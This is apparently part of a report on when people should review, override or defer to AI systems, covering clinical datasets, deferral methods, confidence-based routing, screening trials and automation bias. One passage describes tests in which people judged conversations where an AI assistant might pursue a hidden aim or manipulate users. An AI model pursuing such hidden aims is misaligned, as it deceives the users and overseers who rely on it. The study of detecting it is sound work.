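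People also see exceptions to a formula that aren't real. In a 1989 paper quoted by CogSci Summaries, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues observed that clinicians left to judge freely "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". They concluded that a judge who relies only on the formula is more accurate overall, even though she will miss the real exceptions.

Part of the explanation is probably that unusual facts are common but few are decisive. The man may have a cold, a deadline or a friend in town. Any of these might keep him at home, and the formula includes none of them. But he presumably had colds and deadlines in many of the weeks behind the 90 percent figure and usually went anyway, so the average already reflects them. A broken leg is different because it almost always keeps people at home. An overseer who overrides the formula whenever she can think of something special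 about a case will do so far too often, because every case has something special about it.

An official who knows only what group a person belongs to has no better number to use than the group's rate, even if the official is convinced that people are unique. A further fact about the person could change the estimate. Some psychologists of Meehl's time objected to applying group rates to individuals. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, called it a "fatal non-sequitur." He argued that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so.

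Unlike Meehl's formulas, a language model can read a note that mentions a broken leg, so it can take into account some of the exceptions that once gave people an advantage. The human reviewer's remaining advantage is information that nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looks.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to data from seven studies of clinicians. In each study, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In the table, an override means that a clinician kept her own answer when the system's was different.

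| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
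| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the first four datasets, the AI system was more accurate than the clinicians, and wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. The clinicians and the system achieved complementarity in the last three, where the clinicians were slightly or clearly better than the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many more experiments.

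Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system can erode people's willingness to correct it. Their counts don't support this very well. In those four datasets, clinicians who started out right kept their answer after seeing wrong advice about 85 to 91 percent of the time. Those who started out wrong rejected correct advice 59 to 84 percent of the time. A simpler reading is that the clinicians stuck to their first answers, and that this did more harm when the AI system was better because more of those answers needed changing. To show that the system's strength changed their behavior, researchers would have to give similar clinicians a weaker system on the same cases.

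The researchers acknowledge that the analysis was not a controlled test of this kind. Tasks, clinicians and AI systems all differed between datasets. Five of the seven datasets, including all four that failed to show complementarity, used a simulated AI system, so the mix of errors the clinicians saw depended on how researchers had built the simulation. Both datasets with a real system showed complementarity. The thousands of answers also came from few distinct cases in most of the studies, with 20 heart tracings in one and only 12 spinal X-rays in another. The X-rays produced the largest gain, about 9 percentage points, but it would be unwise to expect that gain in an ordinary clinic.

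Contrary to the assumption that people leave shared answers alone, clinicians in the colorectal study also abandoned 245 wrong answers and 173 right ones that the software had given too. Reconsidering a case can therefore correct some errors that the clinician and the software both made. Campagner and colleagues derive a more general condition that accounts for these changes. It uses the net loss on shared answers, which is the number of shared right answers that people abandon minus the number of shared wrong ones. Right overrides minus wrong overrides must exceed this net loss, and so must the number of times people rightly give way to the software minus the number of times they wrongly do. For the X-rays, the two balances were 45 − 9 = 36 for overrides and 38 − 5 = 33 for giving way, both above the net loss of 16 − 10 = 6.

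### Why shared errors shrink the gain

A person can correct an AI system's error only if she doesn't make the same error herself, so how much accuracy she can add depends on how often both are wrong on the same cases. The next table keeps the accuracies from the invented example, 900 cases right for the system and 800 for the person, and changes only how much their errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Best possible team |
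|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 80 | 180 | 980 |
| As in the worked example | 40 | 60 | 160 | 960 |
| Person wrong wherever the AI is | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 |

More overlap between the person's errors and the system's lowers the maximum and makes any gain harder to achieve. When the errors never coincide, the system is right in two disagreements for every one in which the person is right. In the worked example, the ratio is 2.67 to one, so she has to be more selective about overriding the system to break even. In the last row, every override is a mistake, so a person who is right 80 percent of the time cannot add any accuracy.

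Doctors and AI systems are likely to share some errors, because a blurred scan is hard for both and an AI system that learned from doctors' past diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. Shared errors were more common than chance would predict in six of the seven datasets. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists and the software were both wrong at first in 1,371 answers, about twice as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. The one exception was the X-ray study, which had 14 shared errors, about as many as chance would predict, and also had the largest gain.

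A hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems for its radiologists should therefore prefer the one whose mistakes its radiologists rarely make. Campagner and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that approach the problem differently from people rather than imitate human reasoning. A system's score alone doesn't show which kind it is.

### Counting the same evidence twice

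Overlap does further harm if people don't notice it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70 percent of cases and falsely flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1 percent.

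If both instead rely on the same laboratory test and always give the same answer, the second flag adds no information, and the chance that the patient is ill is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who mistakes the second flag for an independent opinion will believe the chance is 83 percent, and may start treating patients even though more than nine in ten of those flagged are healthy. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

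Amin and colleagues build a model to find out when the mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. The person and the AI system estimate an unknown quantity, each by averaging pieces of evidence from a common pool. The person has precision p, the AI system has precision a, and what everyone knew beforehand has precision p₀. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so it rises with the amount of evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

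- person alone: 1/(p₀ + p)
- AI alone: 1/(p₀ + a)
- person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p₀ + p + a

In the last formula, 1/T is the error the person would have if all the evidence really were separate, and the other term is the error added by the overlap. The table gives the results for p₀ = p = 1 and an overlap of two thirds. Its last column is for an ideal person who knows exactly which evidence is new.

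| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person neglecting the overlap | Ideal person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak system makes the person slightly less accurate, even though its advice contains real information. The person and the middle system are more accurate together than either is alone, while the strong system is more accurate without the person.

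How much of this happens depends on the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the AI system's evidence, its advice always makes her more accurate. Above half, a weak system makes her less accurate, and only a strong enough one helps. With the values in the table, once the overlap passes three quarters, the two together are never the best choice, and an organisation should use whichever is better alone. At any level of overlap, a person who neglects it eventually does worse than the system alone as the system improves. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable in the long run unless people get better at using AI. The ideal person never does worse than the system, but in the last row her advantage is only 0.002, so even perfect training would then add very little accuracy.

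This result is theoretical, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real domains to future work. They argue that the overlap should stay about the same as AI systems improve, because a better system draws more evidence from the same pool, but they accept that a new sensor or a change in how people work would alter it. The model also covers only one kind of mistake. In six of the seven clinical datasets, people more often erred by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that clinicians often gave the AI system too little weight. Correlation neglect may matter more when the doctor and the AI system agree, since the doctor then has little reason to look again.

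### When there is no agreed right answer

All of these calculations treat every error as equally bad. Suppose that in the worked example each right override finds a cancer that the software missed and each wrong one recalls a healthy woman. The team with 898 right answers then finds 30 more cancers than the software would alone, but also recalls 32 more healthy women. It is less accurate than the software, but most screening programmes would surely prefer it. Weighting the errors by their harm, as in the Wisconsin bail study, solves this problem if people can agree on the weights.

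A more serious objection is that some decisions have no agreed right answer against which to measure accuracy. No later event shows how long a prison sentence should have been, or which of two families had the better claim to a flat. Even in medicine, the "right" answer is sometimes the consensus of a panel, so an accuracy score partly measures agreement with the panel. Ferrario and colleagues accept that complementarity depends on reference answers like these. They add that it describes only past cases, so a doctor cannot determine from it whether to trust the AI system about her current patient.

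One answer is to treat complementarity, where a human and an AI system together do better than either alone, as evidence of reliability rather than as the goal. This view starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives good results. A patient is then justified in accepting a diagnosis if the doctor and the AI system, working together under a fixed procedure, form a reliable process. A record of complementarity is strong evidence that they do, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a doctor who always follows a system that makes no errors cannot improve on it, but the two still form a reliable process.

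Two other kinds of evidence also count. One is whether the task makes sense by the standards of the field, including whether the labels measure the right thing. If a benefits office trained a fraud model on which claimants its caseworkers had suspected in the past, a team of caseworkers and the model could achieve perfect complementarity at predicting suspicion and be no better at finding fraud. The other is whether the institution trains its staff, monitors results, checks for unequal error rates between groups and makes someone responsible for mistakes.

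Whether a human check is worthwhile also depends on the time and resources it takes. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who compares voices on recordings with the help of software. The examiner and the software usually agree, and working through the remaining differences improves accuracy slightly but delays investigations and court hearings. Ferrario and colleagues propose counting complementarity as efficient only if the gain per unit of resources spent exceeds a threshold that the institution sets and justifies in public. In the worked example, the better team gets 14 more cases right than the AI system alone. If the person spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, each additional right answer takes about 2 hours and 23 minutes of her time, which is little for catching a cancer that would otherwise be missed but a lot for correcting a misfiled form.

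This account deals well with labels that are late, incomplete or badly chosen. It is less convincing when there is no right answer, because a reliable process is one that usually gives adequate answers, and someone has to decide what counts as adequate. Two judges who disagree about how severe a sentence should be will also disagree about whether a process for setting sentences is reliable. A court can still check whether similar defendants receive similar sentences, and whether the judge considered facts that the software lacked. But an accuracy score for the sentences would measure only how closely they match the views of whoever supplied the labels.

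## Which cases should go to the AI system, to a person, or to both?

A person who checks an AI system's decisions can make them more accurate and still cost more than she saves. The reviewer in the earlier example raised the number of right answers in 1,000 cases from 900 to 914. If each error costs €1,000 and each review costs €20, the 14 additional right answers save €14,000, but reviewing all 1,000 cases costs €20,000, a net loss of €6,000. If all 14 came from 300 cases that the organisation could have picked out beforehand, reviewing only those would have cost €6,000 and produced a net gain of €8,000.

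### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

The general rule compares two expected costs. Let C be the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. On a given kind of case, the AI system is right with probability p, and the decision after a review is right with probability q. Accepting the system's answer costs (1 − p)C on average, and a review costs (1 − q)C + r. The review is worthwhile when

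q − p > r/C

With C = 1,000 and r = 20, the reviewer must be at least two percentage points more likely to be right than the system. Over all 1,000 cases in the example, she is only 1.4 points more likely to be right, so reviewing everything fails the test. In the 300 selected cases, the difference is 4.7 points, which meets the threshold.

Both probabilities are for a particular kind of case, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall may still be worth paying to review some kinds. Since q cannot exceed 1, the rule also means that even a reviewer who is never wrong isn't worth €20 on cases where the system is right more than 98 percent of the time. That limit depends on the stakes, and rises to 99.98 percent if an error costs €100,000.

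Seeing the system's answer first may also make a reviewer more or less accurate. An organisation then has three expected costs to compare: those of the AI system alone, the person alone, and the person with AI advice.

False positives and false negatives usually do different amounts of harm. Suppose that missing a disease counts as a loss of 1,000, a false alarm as 50 and a review as 10. The AI system estimates each patient's chance of being ill as x, and its estimates are well calibrated. The expected loss is 1,000x if the system clears the patient automatically and 50(1 − x) if it flags her, so without a reviewer it should flag anyone whose chance of illness is above 4.8 percent. With a reviewer who catches 90 percent of ill patients and clears 90 percent of healthy ones, the expected loss is 100x + 5(1 − x) + 10.

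| Chance of illness | AI clears | AI flags | Person decides | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 49.8 | 15.5 | AI clears |
| 5% | 50.0 | 47.5 | 19.8 | Person decides |
| 15% | 150.0 | 42.5 | 29.3 | Person decides |
| 50% | 500.0 | 25.0 | 62.5 | AI flags |

In this example, human review is worthwhile when the estimated risk of illness is between about 1.7 and 24 percent. The system is least certain at 50 percent, but a person should not decide those cases, because she would miss one ill patient in ten and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Sending staff the cases closest to 50 percent would therefore be a mistake. The example assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every level of risk, which an organisation would have to check.

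### Learning when to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, analysed a rule of this kind, later called the reject option. The machine reads a character if its most probable reading is probable enough, and otherwise leaves it for someone else. This is the cost rule with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, so the machine passes the case on when 1 − p exceeds r/C. Assuming a perfect reviewer is reasonable for a clerk retyping a smudged digit, but not for a physician with a difficult diagnosis.

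In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel dropped the assumption that the human reviewer is perfect. Their method, learning to defer, trains the AI system and the deferral rule together. When the rule passes a training case to the person, the person's error on that case counts against the rule, so it learns to defer only where the person is likely to do better than the AI system. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag simplified the idea in 2020 by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible output of a classifier, so a system that chooses among ten diseases has eleven outputs. They also found a training objective that, with enough data, leads to the best combination of classifier and deferral rule.

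Training the two together lets a system specialise in the cases it will handle, even if it does badly on those that will go to the expert anyway. But this makes it a poor substitute for the expert when she is ill or overloaded.

These methods need three things for each past case: the information the AI system would have had, the right answer, and the reviewer's answer. Many organisations lack the reviewer's answer. Engineers can run a new AI system on old records, but they can't go back and ask a radiologist what she would have said without the software. If an office has sent only its hardest cases to people, its records don't show how well those people handle easy ones.

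The methods also assume that the reviewer's behaviour is fixed. Amin and colleagues point out that these methods pass a case to a person without sharing what the AI system found, and don't account for how her beliefs may change in response to the system. But a deferral rule changes the mix of cases the reviewer sees. A caseworker who used to handle every claim now gets only the doubtful ones, and may become more suspicious or more tired.

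Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, try to relax two of these restrictions. Their method learns from past records how people's answers change with the way the AI output is presented. It can then choose a policy to suit the current cost of a person's time, without retraining. In a sarcasm-recognition test using simulated people modelled on real participants, always consulting the person was 72 percent accurate. A policy that consulted the person on about 10 percent of cases was 81 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for the best fixed policy. The method's guarantees hold only if the records show every option being used at least occasionally on every kind of case. Few organisations will have such records unless they deliberately vary their procedure.

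### When low confidence picks the wrong cases

A simpler and more common approach is to send people the cases on which the AI system reports low confidence. Its weakness is that confidence is at best an estimate of p, while the cost rule depends on the difference between q and p. Low-confidence cases are hard for the system, but many of them are hard for people too.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing by confidence on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions. The researchers used 40 percent of the questions to calibrate both sets of confidence ratings and choose thresholds, then tested routing on the other 952.

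The model alone was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, and a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9 percent. The best routing rule was right on 69.3 percent, which is four more questions than the model alone. Three of those four came from a single set of factual questions whose answers people could look up.

Part of the reason is that people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78 percent accuracy. But the rule achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence, the model was right 37.7 percent of the time and people 35.2 percent. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 53.3 percent. The model and the people got different questions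 right, but the confidence scores did not show whose answer to use.

Routing by the model's confidence failed most clearly on deception tasks, in which participants read conversations or records where an AI assistant might be pursuing a hidden aim. On these tasks, the model's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance. In one of these sets, people were better at noticing manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats. Routing by the content of a conversation might therefore work better than routing by confidence, although Xu and colleagues did not test this.

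A single question can also be divided between an AI system and people. In one test, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was low. This helped with some factual questions and long texts but failed completely on deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote subquestions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so no one could answer that question.

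The study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it found, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger than the 0.4 points measured. The participants were also not experts. Specialists would be right more often on the scientific questions, so there would be more to gain from routing, though probably less with a stronger model.

The AI's confidence can be a good basis for assigning cases on other tasks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true with the help of GPT-4o's probability estimates, and measured their accuracy at each level of the estimate. If a well-calibrated model gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, accepting its verdict is right 95 percent of the time. People who saw such confident estimates were right less often, so the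 best policy was to automate those statements and give people the uncertain ones.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on participants. They had predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points. Automating the cases where the model was confident and giving people the rest was better than full automation. Showing people the model's estimates for the cases they received made no detectable difference, since they learned little from uncertain estimates. But the estimates clearly helped when a person had to decide every case.

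In the August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues also estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model. The best policy would send people far fewer statements, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this from the earlier participants' results rather than running a new experiment. The calculation assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues note that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI system share information, as they do when both look at the same X-ray.

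### Assigning X-rays instead of sharing them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and based its predictions only on the image. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

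CheXpert's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The predictions helped when the predicted probability was close to 0 or 100 percent and made the radiologists less accurate when it was in between. The radiologists did benefit from seeing the clinical history, which the software lacked, and this is a reason not to automate every case.

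The researchers modeled how the radiologists changed their estimates. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI evidence only 0.26. They also neglected the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading of the same image. Underweighting the AI evidence would, on its own, make the advice less useful but not harmful, because an estimate that moves only part of the way in the right direction still improves. Neglecting the overlap can move the estimate in the wrong direction. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

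The argument for assigning cases to either the AI system or a radiologist, instead of sharing them, is that radiologists make mistakes when they combine the system's prediction with their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they should always see the prediction, and the only question would be whether a case was worth their time. Far more cases would then go to radiologists with AI help.

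Results also varied widely around the average, and 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI predictions. According to other research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably identifies the radiologists who benefit, so a hospital could not rely on either to decide who should see the predictions. Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well tend to gain more.

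Gao and colleagues reanalysed part of these data, known as Collab-CXR. For each X-ray, their policy chose between the software alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the software. They measured performance by how close the stated probability was to the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted a penalty whenever a radiologist took part. A penalty of 0.02 sets the same threshold as when a review costs €20 and an error costs €1,000. The table shows how many of the 65 test X-rays involved a radiologist under this policy.

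| Cost of a radiologist's reading | Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) | Cardiomediastinal abnormality (unusual heart or central chest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The same radiologists, looking at the same images, helped much more with airspace opacity than with cardiomediastinal abnormalities. When there was no penalty for using their time, the policy scored 0.795 on airspace opacity, compared with 0.697 for the software alone. On cardiomediastinal abnormalities, it involved radiologists in 51 of the 65 X-rays and scored 0.768, the same as the software alone.

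With only 65 test X-rays, the exact numbers are uncertain, and the policy's advantage over the best single arrangement for all cases was at most 0.028 on average. When time was not counted as a cost, that single arrangement was a radiologist with AI help. This is in some tension with the conclusion that assisted readings are rarely the best choice, although an arrangement can be the best one to use for every case without being the best for many individual cases. The reanalysis supports choosing an arrangement based on the finding and the cost, but it gives weaker support for withholding the software's predictions from radiologists.

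The value of an assisted reading can also change after a hospital buys the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software reported at first and 12 percent by the second year, though some still rejected about half and others almost none. Patients' mortality did not change, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about whether the radiologists were right to agree with the software more often.

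The follow-up scans are more informative about overrides in which a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not reported. In 54 percent of these patients' scans within the next 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms. But treatment may have dissolved some clots, and physicians choose which patients to scan again, so the error rate is unknown.

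### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Much larger tests of allocation have taken place in ordinary breast screening. MASAI varied the number of readers by risk score. The German study PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, kept two readers for every scan but changed the information they saw. Its software marked more than half of the scans as normal. It also showed a warning if a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious.

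| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women | About 106,000 | About 463,000 |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Radiologists chose whether to use the software |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 21 and 19 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Radiologists' workload | 44% fewer readings | Still two readers per scan |

In MASAI, the new routine found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with far less work, but it also led to about two more recalls per 1,000. Any plausible weighting of missed cancers against unnecessary recalls would favour the new routine, unless many of the additional cancers would never have harmed anyone.

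The main risk of removing a second reader is that screening will miss more cancers. Gommers and colleagues found 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI support, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, which is within the trial's preset limit of 20 percent more. MASAI therefore shows that the new routine was not much worse at avoiding missed cancers and may well have been better.

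The trial doesn't show how much of the gain in detection came from allocating readers by risk, because the software's scores and marks may also have helped radiologists find cancers that two unaided readers would have missed. The allocation explains most of the reduction in work.

PRAIM is weaker evidence about cause and effect because its 119 radiologists, at 12 sites, chose when to use the software. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but radiologists may have chosen the software for unrecorded reasons. The paper also has no results on interval cancers.

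PRAIM illustrates that a radiologist's second look is far more valuable on a scan with a software warning than on one picked at random, even though radiologists rejected most of the warnings. The software issued about 4,000 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 19 or so warnings. Ordinary screening finds one cancer in every 150 to 200 women.

Radiologists in both studies still read the scans with the lowest scores, where the cost rule is hardest to satisfy because the software is almost always right. Whether full deferral is justified depends on how many cancers they catch among those scans and how many healthy women they recall. Neither number can be worked out from the detection rate for the whole programme.

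### What the formula leaves out

C is a single number, but some errors can be undone and others can't. If a benefits office wrongly delays a payment, it can pay later with interest if the claimant notices and complains. But if she has lost her home in the meantime, no correction will restore what she had. An organisation can assign a higher C to irreversible errors, but dividing the decision is often better. The benefits office might let software approve claims by itself but allow only a caseworker to stop a payment. It would then lose some money to wrong approvals, and would have to judge whether the protection for claimants was worth the loss.

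Time affects both sides of the rule. Waiting for a reviewer can do harm, as when a patient is having a stroke. That harm belongs in r and may outweigh the cost of her labour. The reviewer's accuracy also depends on how long she has. An organisation that measures q in a study where people take five minutes per case may overestimate it if its staff get only thirty seconds. When a car must brake within a second, there is no time for review, so its designers have to make the choice in advance.

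Using the formula also requires agreement on how bad each kind of error is. In the Wisconsin bail study, the case for preferring the judge to the risk score depended on how bad it is to demand bail unnecessarily compared with releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Statisticians can calculate the threshold at which the preference changes, but they have no special authority to say which side of it a county should be on. Even p and q have no clear meaning unless people agree on what the right answer is.

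Some people have a claim to be heard by a person, regardless of whether this makes the decision more accurate. A father who may lose custody of his child can reasonably want to explain himself to someone who can change the outcome. A hearing may improve accuracy by bringing out facts that aren't in the file, but even if he accepted that the software is right more often than the judge, he could still object to being judged without a chance to answer. In some cases the law also requires a person to take part.

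Finally, p is estimated from past cases and may not apply to a case unlike any of them. A hospital might replace its scanners, or a new kind of work might produce payslips that a fraud model has never processed. The AI system's confidence may stay high on such cases. Software that compares each new case with the training data can detect some of them. A person may not know the answer either, but she can ask for more information or postpone the decision. This caution is most useful when nobody has a reliable estimate of p.

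### A procedure for allocating cases

An organisation could combine the cost rule with these considerations in the following order.

1. Set aside the cases that a person must decide whatever the comparison of accuracy shows. These include cases where the law requires it, where the affected person has a strong claim to a hearing, or where there is no agreed right answer. Software can still collect documents or check arithmetic for them.

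2. Decide how bad each kind of error is, and publish the ratio. The people who answer for the service should do this, with advice from those it affects, before anyone knows which arrangement the numbers will favour. Include the cost of delay in the cost of a review.

3. Divide the remaining cases into a few kinds, using only information that is available before the decision. The AI system's risk score is one candidate, but the Collab-CXR results suggest separating cases by the question at issue as well. Create a separate group for cases unlike the training data, and send these to a person by default.

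4. Test all three arrangements, the AI system alone, the person alone and the person with AI advice, on the organisation's own cases and with its own staff. The AI system can answer every case in the background without affecting anyone. Chance should decide whether the reviewer sees its answer. If the same person has to judge a case both ways, leave a gap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues used at least two weeks in one part of their experiment. Give reviewers the same amount of time that they will have in practice.

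For each kind of case, the trial needs about 3,200 cases per arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 90 percent accuracy from 92 percent. A small clinic will have to group its cases broadly or share the trial with other clinics. If making the decision can prevent anyone from learning the right answer, as when a judge sets bail, the organisation can only estimate a range for the AI system's accuracy.

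5. Apply the cost rule to each kind of case and choose the cheapest arrangement. If the results are too close to call, prefer the arrangement whose errors are easier to discover and reverse. Check error rates for different groups of people too, because an arrangement can be cheapest on average and still concentrate its mistakes on a few.

6. After the rule takes effect, continue to send a small random sample of automated cases to a reviewer who can't see the AI system's answer. Without such a sample, the organisation would gradually lose the ability to tell whether p and q still had the values it measured. The sample also needs some ordinary cases from the reviewers' share, judged with and without advice.

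7. Repeat the trial when the software, the staff or the mix of cases changes substantially, and also after the first year if nothing obvious has changed. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study came to accept the software's positive findings so much more often that a trial from the first few months would soon have been out of date.

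## Why do people accept wrong AI advice and reject right advice?

A reviewer who sees an AI system's answer can accept a wrong answer, which is called automation bias, or reject a right one, which is called under-reliance. Warning reviewers about one of these mistakes may lead them to make more of the other. A warning or an explanation improves a reviewer's judgment only if it makes her better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more or less willing to accept advice in general.

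*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she recalls a healthy woman for more tests because the software marked a harmless spot, and an error of omission if she overlooks a visible tumour because the software marked nothing. Omissions are harder to guard against because the software gives her no advice to question.

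### Counting right and wrong switches

Researchers can tell the two mistakes apart if they record a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI in this or a similar way. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The most informative are the four in which the first answer and the advice disagree about a yes-or-no question:

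| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched incorrectly |

Two rates summarise these patterns, and a good overseer scores high on both. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's answer when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps her answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

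An override rate alone doesn't show how often people accept wrong advice or how often they reject right advice. Suppose Anna and Ben each disagree with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 70 of them. Each keeps their own answer 30 times.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Right advice followed | 65 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 25 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
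| Final answers right | 90 | 58 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Anna is an excellent overseer, while Ben's choices are no better than random, since he rejects 30 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice. If his manager tells him to override less and he cuts his overrides to 10, still at random, he will get about 66 cases right instead of 58, but he will catch only 3 of the system's 30 errors instead of 9.

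Measuring how often people agree with the system or switch to its answer is uninformative for the same reason. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't help much either. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, whether or not it is right.

A weakness of the better measures is that they require people to answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments did this, but many workplaces show the advice straight away. People who have already committed to an answer may behave differently, so these experiments could underestimate how much people defer to AI at work. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, which about half of the papers acknowledge as a limitation.

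### How the mistakes arise

A person who checks 500 answers and finds no errors has learned that the system is usually right. She can then reasonably check less carefully, as long as the system and the cases stay the same. But if an update makes the system worse, she may be slow to notice because she has stopped doing the checks that would reveal the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested how radiologists respond when a system that has been right begins to make mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced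 readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

The effects are very large, and experience gave only partial protection. But the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions to the same readers, so it doesn't separate the effect of the early run of success from the effect of seeing any suggestion at all. We also shouldn't expect a drop this large in an ordinary clinic, where the advice comes from a real product with a different error rate.

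Deference can be much harder to find in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. They could still have accepted an occasional wrong suggestion without changing their notes enough for the classifier to detect.

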